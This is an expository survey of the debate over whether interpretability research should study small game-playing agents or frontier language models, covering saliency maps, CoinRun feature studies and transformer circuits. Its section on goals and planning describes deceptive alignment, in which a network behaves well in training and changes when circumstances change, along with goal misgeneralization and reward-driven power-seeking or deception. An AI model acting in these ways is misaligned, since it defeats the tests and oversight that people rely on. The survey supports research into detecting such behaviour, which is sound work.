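# Small game-playing agents or frontier language models: the dispute over where interpretability research should work

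## What the dispute is about

Mechanistic interpretability research aims to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that produce it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called parameters, are set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer. The people who build a network can therefore usually measure what it does without knowing how it does it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) state the aim in its most demanding form, as a complete specification of the computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, the outline a programmer writes before the program. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) prefer a practical test, by which people understand how a network makes decisions if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict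 its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

People who do interpretability research for the sake of AI safety disagree about which networks to study. Suppose a researcher has one year to spend on a single network. She could choose one that guides a cartoon mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. It has 3.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and she could aim to explain almost everything it does. Or she could choose a frontier language model, one of the most capable of its time and the sort behind the leading commercial assistants. She would then hope to explain some part of its behavior, such as why it refuses one request and grants a very similar one. If the year went well, she might have a nearly full account of a maze network that poses no danger, or an account of a small part of a system that companies already use.

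### A small agent and a language model

The maze network is a small agent, meaning a network of up to some tens of millions of parameters that chooses actions in a game or puzzle. Researchers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outcomes of their actions instead of showing them correct moves. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a later study, describes it in detail. At every step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of the maze and passes it through 15 convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture and respond to a pattern wherever it occurs. The agent then moves up, right, down or left, or stays put. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns a reward of 10. Training ran for 200 million steps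 on 100,000 computer-generated mazes.

An agent like this has two outputs. The policy gives the probability of each action: at some junction it might put 0.7 on up, 0.2 on right and divide the rest among the other three. The value function is a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come. It shrinks future rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

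Here s is the current situation, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the ways the episode might go if the agent follows its policy. With γ at 0.99, a cheese worth 10 counts as about 9 if the agent reaches it in ten steps and about 6 if it takes fifty.

Training uses the two outputs together. The agent plays, and a standard training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, compares the rewards that followed each action with the value function's estimate. It then adjusts the parameters to make the action more likely in that kind of situation if the rewards were better than the estimate, and less likely if they were worse. It also corrects the estimate. No one writes "get the cheese" into the network. The reward is outside the network and affects it only by changing the parameters. If the agent has a goal, researchers have to infer it from behaviour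 or find it in the activations, the numbers that the network computes on a given input.

A language model takes in text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens or more, compared with the maze agent's five actions. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a long answer takes thousands of runs. Developers first train the model to predict the next token throughout an enormous amount of human writing, where the right answer at each point is the token the writer used.

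Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Developers reward answers that human raters prefer, or code that passes its tests, and the training loop then closely resembles the maze agent's, with tokens in place of moves. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of approach from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe searching transcripts from this stage of training for odd behaviour in Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model of that year. The two kinds of network share this training method but differ greatly in architecture and size. Most language models are transformers, in which the computation at each token can draw on all the tokens before it, while the maze agent applies filters to a picture. Companies now rarely publish parameter counts for their frontier models, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters,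 50,000 times as many as the maze network.

### Three tools

Researchers study the internals of both kinds of network with many of the same tools. Three are very common, and a small invented example shows how each works.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. For example, a small game-playing agent might have to fetch a key and then open a door. A researcher records one layer's activations in 1,000 game positions, labels each position "has the key" or "no key", and fits a weighted sum of the activations that is positive when the agent has the key and negative when it doesn't. If the sum also classifies 200 new positions correctly, the layer contains the information, but the agent may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend treating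 probe results as hypotheses.

A causal intervention tests whether the network uses a piece of information. The researcher changes activations or parameters and observes the effect on behaviour. In the key game, she runs the agent on a position where it holds the key, saves one group of activations, and pastes them into a run where it does not. If the agent now heads for the locked door without the key, those activations carry the information that it has the key, and the rest of the network acts on it. As a control, she pastes in activations from a different position without the key, which should not change the behaviour. Even a careful intervention can put the network into a state that ordinary play never produces, and the resulting behaviour may reflect that unusual state more than the mechanism under study.

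A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour without retraining it. To make a language model write more formally, she could run it on fifty formal and fifty casual letters, average one layer's activations over each set, and subtract the casual average from the formal one to get a vector v. She then adds a multiple of this vector, αv, to the same layer's activations during a new run. A positive α should make the text more formal, and a negative α more casual. Like a probe, the vector depends on labelled examples, as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out, so somebody must already have the concept in mind. But she doesn't need to know how the model produces formal prose. Some researchers consider this kind of control a success in itself, while others consider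 it a poor substitute for explaining how the model works.

### Why goals and planning

Training searches through possible parameter settings for ones that score well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if the resulting network also searches. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. For example, a network is an optimizer if it computes where each of several routes would lead and takes the one that scores best on its objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the search took place in its designer's head. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that is an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

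A maze illustrates the danger. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours either goal. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might competently go to the wrong thing. This is now called goal misgeneralization, and researchers have since produced a real case in a video game called CoinRun.

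Hubinger and colleagues draw two worries from this. The first is that search might arise where no programmer intended it, and a system that searches hard for ways to raise its score may take extreme actions. The second is that search might be wanted but aim at the wrong objective. In the worst version of the second, which they call deceptive alignment, a capable network behaves well in training because doing so serves some other objective, and it stops behaving well when circumstances change. Behavioural tests could miss such a network. Hubinger and colleagues also define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its inputs and outputs, so determining whether a system is one is a task for interpretability research.

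Why would training produce a network that searches, when a bundle of good habits might do? Their answer is a small model of where the effort goes. Suppose an environment comes in N varieties, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget P of optimization power, in bits, where one bit halves the range of possible policies. A network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) to find. What remains of the budget has to spread over all N varieties, while the network's own search applies in full to whichever variety it meets. Each variety therefore gets

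(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and training should favour the x that makes this largest. Take invented numbers: P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x, so x can be at most 100. With 5 varieties, pure habit (x = 0) gives each of them 200 bits and maximal search gives 100. With 50 varieties, habit gives only 20, and search still gives 100. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. Its point is that varied tasks favour search. They add an argument from brevity: a rule for finding the way through any maze can be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze, and training tends to favour compact solutions. Mazes, chess and Go are among their own examples, so on this argument a puzzle-playing agent is a sensible place to look.

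They also expected that it would be hard to tell whether a given network searches, partly because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. On AXRP (2021), an interview podcast on AI risk, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define". Researchers who look for learned planning often settle for something weaker than a full search, namely learned computation that represents future actions and uses them to choose the present one. A learned goal is separate from planning, since an agent could represent where the cheese is and head towards it without a plan. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda asked whether trained agents represent goals internally, to what extent they form plans, and whether anyone can identify either. He thought it fairly likely that human-level AI would involve a lot of reinforcement learning, and he advised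 newcomers to start with the smallest system that works.

### The positions and the questions between them

One camp argues that researchers should first study learned goals and planning in small agents, where a full explanation is feasible and checkable. The other argues that they should work on frontier language models, because those models pose the risk and even a partial explanation can help. Researchers in the middle would train a known flaw into a language model and test whether interpretability methods can find it.

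This dispute differs somewhat from the one between ambitious interpretability, which aims at full understanding of networks, and pragmatic interpretability, which aims at whatever understanding helps with a safety problem now. A researcher can seek a full explanation of a language model, as Anthropic's team did for years before turning towards safety work with an earlier payoff, a change Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Some researchers' positions have also changed. In 2023 Nanda was inviting people to reverse-engineer game-playing agents, but he is the first-named author of the 2025 DeepMind statement, which calls for a higher standard of justification for projects on toy models.

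Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions. The first is whether anyone can find goals and planning inside a network at all. Convincing evidence would require something like an intervention that sends the agent to a different target, or makes it follow a different plan, in the way the explanation predicts. A probe alone is not enough. Failure on a network of 3.5 million parameters would discourage anyone hoping to interpret larger ones, though size is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Nanda remarks that small image models had generally been harder to interpret than larger ones.

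Sharkey and colleagues separate two open questions: whether methods developed on small agents transfer to language models, and whether conclusions about small agents do. A technique for locating a goal in a maze agent might work on a transformer even if the transformer stores its goals in a different form. Defenders of research on small agents therefore need only one kind of transfer to succeed, so a complete sceptic has to doubt both.

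A failure might appear in small agents before it appears in language models, and it can serve as a warning even if the two kinds of system work differently inside. The red-door maze, for example, gives developers reason to worry about any system whose training reward fits two goals equally well. The disagreement is over whether developers can learn anything from such warnings that they would not learn as soon, or sooner, by watching language models.

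The dispute is also about whether success on small agents is misleading. A method may work on a maze-solving agent because mazes are simple, and researchers may keep studying such agents because the method works on them. This is the streetlight effect, named after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Researchers might only waste a year, but developers might also be falsely reassured about a deployed model if they rely on methods that nobody has shown to work on it.

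## From Atari and CoinRun to language models, 2016 to 2022

In 2015 a team at DeepMind published a network that had learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image. The result drew many researchers into reinforcement learning with neural networks, and some of them wanted to know what the networks had learned. Atari games were convenient for studying this because anyone can see what is on the screen, the score is unambiguous, and the entire state of a game fits into 1,024 bits of memory.

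### Heat maps on Atari games

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) examined deep Q-networks, the type of agent DeepMind had used, on three Atari games. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward for each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers recorded 120,000 game states and mapped them so that states with similar activations in the last hidden layer lay close together. They coloured the map by facts such as the player's position and looked for clusters. Beside each state they displayed a saliency map, a heat map over the game picture that marks the pixels that most affect the network's output.

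They computed their saliency maps with calculus, as the rate at which the output changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found maps of this kind hard to read. They blamed the fact that a tiny change to separate pixels usually gives a picture that has no physical meaning in the game. Their alternative was to blur one small patch of the picture, as if the agent were unsure what was there, and measure how far the output moves. For a patch centred on pixel (i, j) the saliency is

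S(i, j) = ½ ‖z − z′‖²

Here z is the list of the network's raw scores for the possible actions on the real picture, before it converts them to probabilities, and z′ is the corresponding list for the blurred picture. Suppose the scores for up, stay and down are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0. The saliency at the ball is ½(1² + 0² + 1²) = 1. If blurring an empty corner changes only one score, by 0.1, the saliency there is 0.005. Greydanus and colleagues measured saliency at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80-by-80 picture, so one map requires 256 blurred copies. A second map, for the value function, uses the squared change in the value estimate.

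The saliency maps suggested different explanations from the ones people formed by watching the agents play. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. It appeared to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim high. But the maps indicated that, while the ball was approaching, the agent's choice depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent was predictable, and that would not work reliably against a different opponent. This is plausible, but the agent had a memory and the blur affected only the latest frame, so the ball may have mattered a good deal through earlier frames.

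Greydanus and colleagues got their best evidence from a case where they independently knew the right answer. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained networks to predict that move. Control networks got random hints. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by behaviour alone, but the saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels for the first group. They then showed videos of one agent of each kind to 31 students. The share who picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy was 35.5% without saliency maps and 58.1% with them. So the maps can expose a shortcut when it occupies its own patch of the screen, as it did here by design.

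Most researchers at the time studied one training algorithm on a few hand-picked games, because training many agents took a lot of computation. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released trained agents for anyone to download, so that researchers wouldn't have to train their own. The collection, called the Atari Zoo, includes at least three training runs for each combination of seven algorithms and 55 games, or more than a thousand networks in total. For many of them, it also includes copies saved partway through training.

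The comparisons gave some reason for caution about generalizing from a single agent. In an agent trained by one algorithm to play the submarine game Seaquest, Such and colleagues found a neuron that responded to submarines, and they confirmed this by collecting the image patches that excited it most. They found no such neuron in agents trained by two evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to the parameters and keep what scores well. They also connected the agents to Lucid, a software library that generates a picture to excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Lucid had produced striking pictures from image classifiers, but its pictures from the Atari agents were only sometimes recognizable, showing a seabed or the lanes of a road, and often were not.

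### Changing the game to test the maps

By 2019 saliency maps were common in papers on game-playing agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

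Atrey and her co-authors proposed stating such claims in a fixed form: a certain thing is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. Researchers can use a claim in this form to make predictions about situations that have not occurred. To create those situations, they used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the game's state directly. Moving a wall of bricks in Toybox produces a real game position, whereas blurring the image produces a picture that the game could never draw.

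The researchers tested three claims on agents they had trained themselves. The most famous is that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball up behind it, where it destroys many bricks without further hits from the paddle. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which seems to support the claim. If the claim is right, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways, but it did not do so reliably. The tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the wall to the left and more salient when they shifted it to the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern.

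The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game somewhat like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to tell where it was on its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's play got worse by different amounts, while the saliency of the score barely changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it gave almost no indication of which changes to the score would make the agent play worse.

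Atrey and colleagues found little support for the last claim, that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. It had looked convincing to people watching the videos, but when the researchers moved each of the five enemies closer and farther away, the correlation between distance and saliency never exceeded 0.063 in absolute value.

These results undermine the claims drawn from saliency maps more than the maps themselves. A saliency map correctly shows how much the output changes when one patch of an image is blurred. The error is to infer that the agent uses a concept such as "tunnel", which it may lack or may have only for tunnels on one side of the screen. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the maps are useful for finding hypotheses, but that testing them takes an experiment. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*,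 a later overview of the field, gives much the same advice. The test was possible because an experimenter can set the game's state at will, which no one can quite do with the situations in which people use a language model.

### Inside a CoinRun agent

In 2020 Jacob Hilton and four colleagues published a study that went further than the Atari work by looking for the parts of a hidden layer that detect objects and by changing the network's parameters to check their findings. Chris Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability team, guided the project's direction.

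Their agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps to the right, past buzzsaws, moving enemies and chasms of lava, to reach a coin at the end of the level. Every level is randomly generated, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a route, as it might in an Atari game. The network was small, with a few hundred thousand parameters, judging by its layers. It received one 64-by-64-pixel picture at a time and had no memory, so the game showed the character's speed in a corner of the picture. Training took about 2 billion steps. The agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, so the value function is easy to interpret as an estimate of the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay.

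Hilton's team wanted to know which activations in a hidden layer raised or lowered that estimate. Dividing an output among its contributors is called attribution. The obvious method multiplies each activation by the rate at which the estimate changes with it, but this can give badly wrong results. Suppose a coin detector has an activation of 3, and the estimate rises in step with the activation up to 1 and then stays flat. At 3 the rate of change is zero, so the method attributes none of the estimate to the coin, although the coin produced the whole rise.

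The team used a remedy called integrated gradients. It scales all the layer's activations up from zero to their actual level and averages the rate of change along the way:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

In this formula, a is the layer's activations, F is the rest of the network from that layer to the value estimate, ∇F is the rate at which the value estimate changes with each activation, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the example, the average rate between 0 and 3 is one third, and multiplying it by 3 gives the coin its full credit of 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the actual value estimate and the estimate with the whole layer set to zero. Hilton's team described positive attribution as "good news" and negative as "bad news".

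The team chose the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, each a grid of activations covering the picture. An attribution for every channel at every position is too much to look at, so the team applied non-negative matrix factorization to a few thousand game pictures. This technique takes a table with a row for each position in each picture and a column for each channel, and approximates the rows as mixtures of a few recurring patterns, with no negative amounts allowed. Because attributions can be negative, the team first separated the positive attributions from the negative ones. Most of the resulting patterns were close to single channels. To label a pattern, the researchers looked at the patches of real game pictures where it was strongest. One pattern responded to coins, another to buzzsaws, and another to enemies moving left.

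They then built a display that coloured each object by its pattern while the agent played, and used it to investigate mistakes. In one failed level, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory of the buzzsaw, jumped too far and hit it. In another case, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background set off the coin detector. In a third, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% when the character, crouching against a mottled background, set off the buzzsaw detector. Neither false detection lasted long enough to affect play.

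A display like this could mislead in the way that saliency maps had, so the team tested it by editing the network. If v is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to buzzsaws, then the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest alone. The team built P into the parameters of the next layer. Since v was nearly a single channel, this amounted to deleting the connections that read the buzzsaw channel. They made a second edited network in the same way for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. As a comparison they also ran the original network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

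| Percentage of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two edits tested the labels causally, and the results supported the labels. The buzzsaw edit increased deaths by buzzsaw about 34-fold and did not change failures from other causes. The second edit also raised failures from enemies moving right, but this counts less against the labels than it seems to, because enemies can turn around.

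The last row shows how much the labels left out. An agent that cannot see buzzsaws at all fails 32.20% of levels because of them, 31.83 percentage points more than the original agent. The edit added 12.39 points, or about 39% of that increase. Hilton's team repeated the procedure but could not get past roughly 50% without damaging other abilities. They concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which their display had missed. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a small agent completely. The best available account of buzzsaws covered less than half of the effect, although they are among the simplest things in the game and the network was about a tenth the size of the maze network that Mini and colleagues later studied.

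The researchers had also designed the network to be easier to interpret. They used five convolutional layers instead of the twelve in the architecture they were adapting, which put most of the object detectors in one layer. They found much less that they could label in the other layers.

Attribution sometimes showed a buzzsaw raising the value estimate in one spot and lowering it in the next. Hilton's team suspected that this happened because some features usually appear together. If the estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, a network can add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall beside it, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same estimate but quite different explanations. Coins did usually raise the estimate, although researchers later found that agents trained on CoinRun can pursue the wrong goal.

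### Varied levels and readable features

Training on random levels affected the features the network learned as well as the agent's skill. When Hilton's team instead trained a network on a fixed set of 100 levels, the object detectors largely disappeared. The value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps remained, and it relied on features that detected irrelevant background objects.

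From this they proposed the diversity hypothesis. It holds that a network will usually develop features people can understand, whether for small visual details, whole objects or the rules of a game, if its training data vary enough in that respect, and only if they do. In CoinRun the arrangement of objects varies, and the team found readable features for objects. The artwork varies little, and the features for small visual details looked like memorized colour patterns. The rules of the game never vary, and the features in the later layers were tangled mixtures. The team argued for "only if" on the grounds that a network that can succeed by memorizing doesn't have to learn general features, and people can seldom make sense of features that aren't general. They had less confidence in the "if", because variety helps only when the varied features matter to the task.

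To test the idea, the researchers chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two of the researchers then separately judged eight features of every network on whether the feature consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows completion rates averaged over both networks, and feature judgments averaged over both networks and both raters.

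| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen no difference between them.

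The trend is strong, but the measurements behind it are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Without that high score, the average for 100 levels would be about 9%. Hilton's team pointed out that the raters could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value estimate, and that they had stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which favours the trend. They called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment covered only one game and one network design, and it could not separate the effects of variety and generalization because both rose together.

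If the hypothesis is right, it poses a problem for both sides of the later dispute. It suggests that a small agent trained on a narrow game is a poor subject, because it will have memorized more and developed fewer interpretable features. Language models train on highly varied text, and Hilton's team expected interpretation to get easier as models took on more complex tasks. But a researcher who works on small agents can choose a game with random levels and control the amount of variety to measure its effect. Running the same experiment on a frontier language model would mean retraining it seven times, which would be very expensive.

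One method that had worked well on large image classifiers did not carry over to the much smaller CoinRun network. The team tried generating pictures to excite particular neurons, a technique that had given mixed results in the Atari Zoo. Beyond the first layer, it produced only featureless clouds of colour, and nothing they tried improved it, including retraining the network on randomly generated artwork. They attributed this to how little visual skill CoinRun demands. The network can recognise an object from a few pixels in a certain arrangement, and such a shortcut behaves unpredictably on pictures unlike those in the game.

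Hilton's team gave two reasons for studying agents. First, reinforcement learning would probably be part of increasingly influential AI systems, so people would need to be able to examine the models it produces. (Others argued in the same year that interpreting agents would help with alignment.) Second, agents make a good testing ground for interpretability techniques, particularly because a game like CoinRun lies on the boundary between memorizing and generalizing. The team also expected the most capable future systems to be large neural networks. Their first requirement for any interpretability research was that its lessons might scale to larger networks, so they studied the small agent partly for what it might teach them about larger models.

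### The turn to language models

Within about a year of the CoinRun study, several of the people best placed to continue it had moved to other work. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and joined colleagues in starting Anthropic. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, at the company. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, it promised tools to make large-scale AI models more interpretable. The announcement's list of the team's earlier research included GPT-3 and two lines of interpretability work on vision models, but not the CoinRun study.

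Olah explained the choice in an interview that year, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. His main argument was that larger and larger models were "basically inevitable" and that large models differ in kind from small ones. For example, some language models answer a question falsely even though they demonstrably have the right answer. A small model can't show this problem, because it struggles to say anything coherent. If so, the most valuable safety research has to use large models. Olah estimated that outsiders get access to them one to three years late, and argued that researchers should therefore work where the models are built.

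He did not think the interpretability methods of the time were ready for this. The largest piece of a network his group had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He told 80,000 Hours that this gap was his greatest fear about his own research programme.

The new group published its first major paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues), in December 2021. The paper justified the move to language models by noting that they were coming into wide use and that people kept discovering capabilities and harmful behaviours in them years after training. Olah and others had already reverse-engineered parts of vision models in a series of articles called the Circuits thread, but nobody had attempted anything comparable for transformers.

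The models they then took apart were tiny. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with two at most, stripped of every component except attention, the mechanism that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. They built up one layer at a time:

- With no attention layers, a model has only the current token to go on. The best it can do is learn which token tends to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack".
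- With one layer, a single earlier token can also shift the odds of what comes next.
- With two layers, a new mechanism appears, which they named an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it then. If a story has mentioned "Tolliver Quench" once, the model can complete the next "Tolliver" correctly, though it never met the name in training.

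Interpretability research on language models therefore began with small networks, closer in size to the CoinRun agent than to GPT-3. Their appeal was that they were simplified versions of the systems companies were deploying, and Elhage and colleagues reported that induction heads also had some relevance in much larger models. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the group's work, lists a full paper on induction heads from March 2022. By September the group was building toy models again, to study how a network packs several unrelated concepts into one neuron. Anthropic described its early progress as reverse-engineering small language models and beginning to understand where pattern-matching in large ones comes from.

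These are all reasons to work on language models, but the reason so few people kept working on agents has to be inferred. The simplest explanation is that few people had ever worked on them, and that the group with the best tools changed employer and subject at the same time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes a field that studied vision models between 2014 and 2020 and moved to language models after he and Olah left to start Anthropic. He doesn't mention game-playing agents. In his account, researchers hardly turned away from agents, because agents had only ever been a sideline to the work on image classifiers.

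Commercial interest probably helped too, since a company that trains large language models has the models, the engineers and a use for the results. It's harder to argue that researchers gave up on agents because the work had failed. The critique of saliency maps and the clouds of colour were discouraging, but Hilton's team ended their study by recommending that people apply existing techniques to more models. Olah told 80,000 Hours that agents that anticipate possible futures before they act would be "very interestingly different" to study, and not necessarily harder.

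## The case for small agents

Different people have made four arguments for studying small agents, for different purposes. The first is that advanced AI may resemble such agents. The second is that some questions about goals and plans arise only in a network that acts. The third is that small networks are the only ones anyone can currently hope to explain completely. The fourth is that other sciences made progress by starting with simple systems. The last two arguments apply to any small network, whether or not it plays a game.

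### Resemblance to future AI

In May 2020, Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak examined what several proposals for making advanced AI safe would need from interpretability research. Most of the proposals involved building or understanding agents. One of them, iterated distillation and amplification, would train an agent to imitate a slower overseer, use the agent to build a stronger overseer, and repeat. Someone has to check in each round that the agent imitates the overseer faithfully. Kirk and colleagues thought interpretability tools might do this by comparing one round with the next, without fully explaining either. They considered the search for unwanted mesa-optimizers one of the most convincing uses of these tools.

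Few people were interpreting agents trained by reinforcement learning, so Kirk and colleagues asked for more such work. They allowed that human-level AI might come from some other method, but they expected that method to be closer to reinforcement learning than to supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labeled with the right answers. They pointed out that reinforcement learning is path-dependent, since an agent's early choices affect which situations it later learns from. Reinforcement learning systems also often include large untrained parts, such as the tree search a chess program uses to try out sequences of moves.

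About half of this has come true. Many frontier language models now work as agents, and reinforcement learning is part of their training, but the first stage of that training, predicting text, is much closer to supervised learning. The resemblance argument is still a good reason to study what reinforcement learning does to a network, but a weaker reason to study it in mazes, because researchers can now study the same process in a language model.

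### Questions about goals and plans

Around the start of 2023, Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gave one instalment to reinforcement learning. He asked about agents' goals and plans, whether agents model their environment or only follow many rules of thumb, and what a circuit for reasoning about future actions would look like. He thought that training a very capable system to find creative ways to earn a reward was particularly likely to produce dangerous behaviour, such as seeking power or deceiving people as a means to something else. Much of the research on these dangers was speculation or inference from behaviour, and he hoped to see it grounded in what happens inside the system.

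He was also puzzled by how agents learn plans. If an agent must fetch a key, cross a room and open a door to get any reward, fetching the key is useful only once it can do the rest. The value of an action therefore depends on what the agent will do later, which keeps changing during training.

The list includes more than twenty projects, graded by difficulty. Other researchers later took up three of them:

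- **Chess.** DeepMind researchers had used probes to find human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games. Nanda suggested replicating some of this on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same kind.
- **CoinRun.** Langosco and colleagues had found that when the coin moves, the agent still goes to the coin's old place at the end of the level. Nanda asked whether the techniques of Hilton's CoinRun study could predict this.
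- **Sokoban.** In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Guez and colleagues had trained agents on it without any built-in planning procedure, and the agents showed some signs of planning. Nanda suggested training a small version and looking inside for evidence either way.

He also proposed training a second network to copy a finished agent's outputs. He guessed that the original would contain "vestigial organs", circuits that were useful early in training and later became obsolete, and that the copy would be cleaner and easier to explain.

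Nanda warned that his expertise was in language models and called his views fairly uninformed. He expected agents to be harder to reverse-engineer than other networks and thought they might be a bad first project. His list is therefore good evidence that the questions were important and open, but little evidence that anyone could answer them. His team at DeepMind has since moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

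### Complete explanations, one size at a time

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives a general reason to work on networks far below the frontier, though he doesn't discuss game-playing agents. He compares understanding a mechanism to using a debugger, which lets a programmer stop a program and inspect everything in it. Without one, the programmer has to print a few values at a time and guess the rest. Gao thinks the difference matters most when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour, for example when the model may be hiding its aims. He adds that future AI will probably look very different from today's, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working, or at least to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

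Gao expects progress to come in steps. If researchers had a fully interpretable GPT-1, the first and smallest of OpenAI's GPT models, studying it would teach them a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. So a method that can never work on frontier models could still be an essential step toward one that does. He also thinks researchers can measure their progress. For example, they can replace a network's activations with the values their explanations predict and see how much worse the network performs. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

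His optimism draws on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the task while everything else was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

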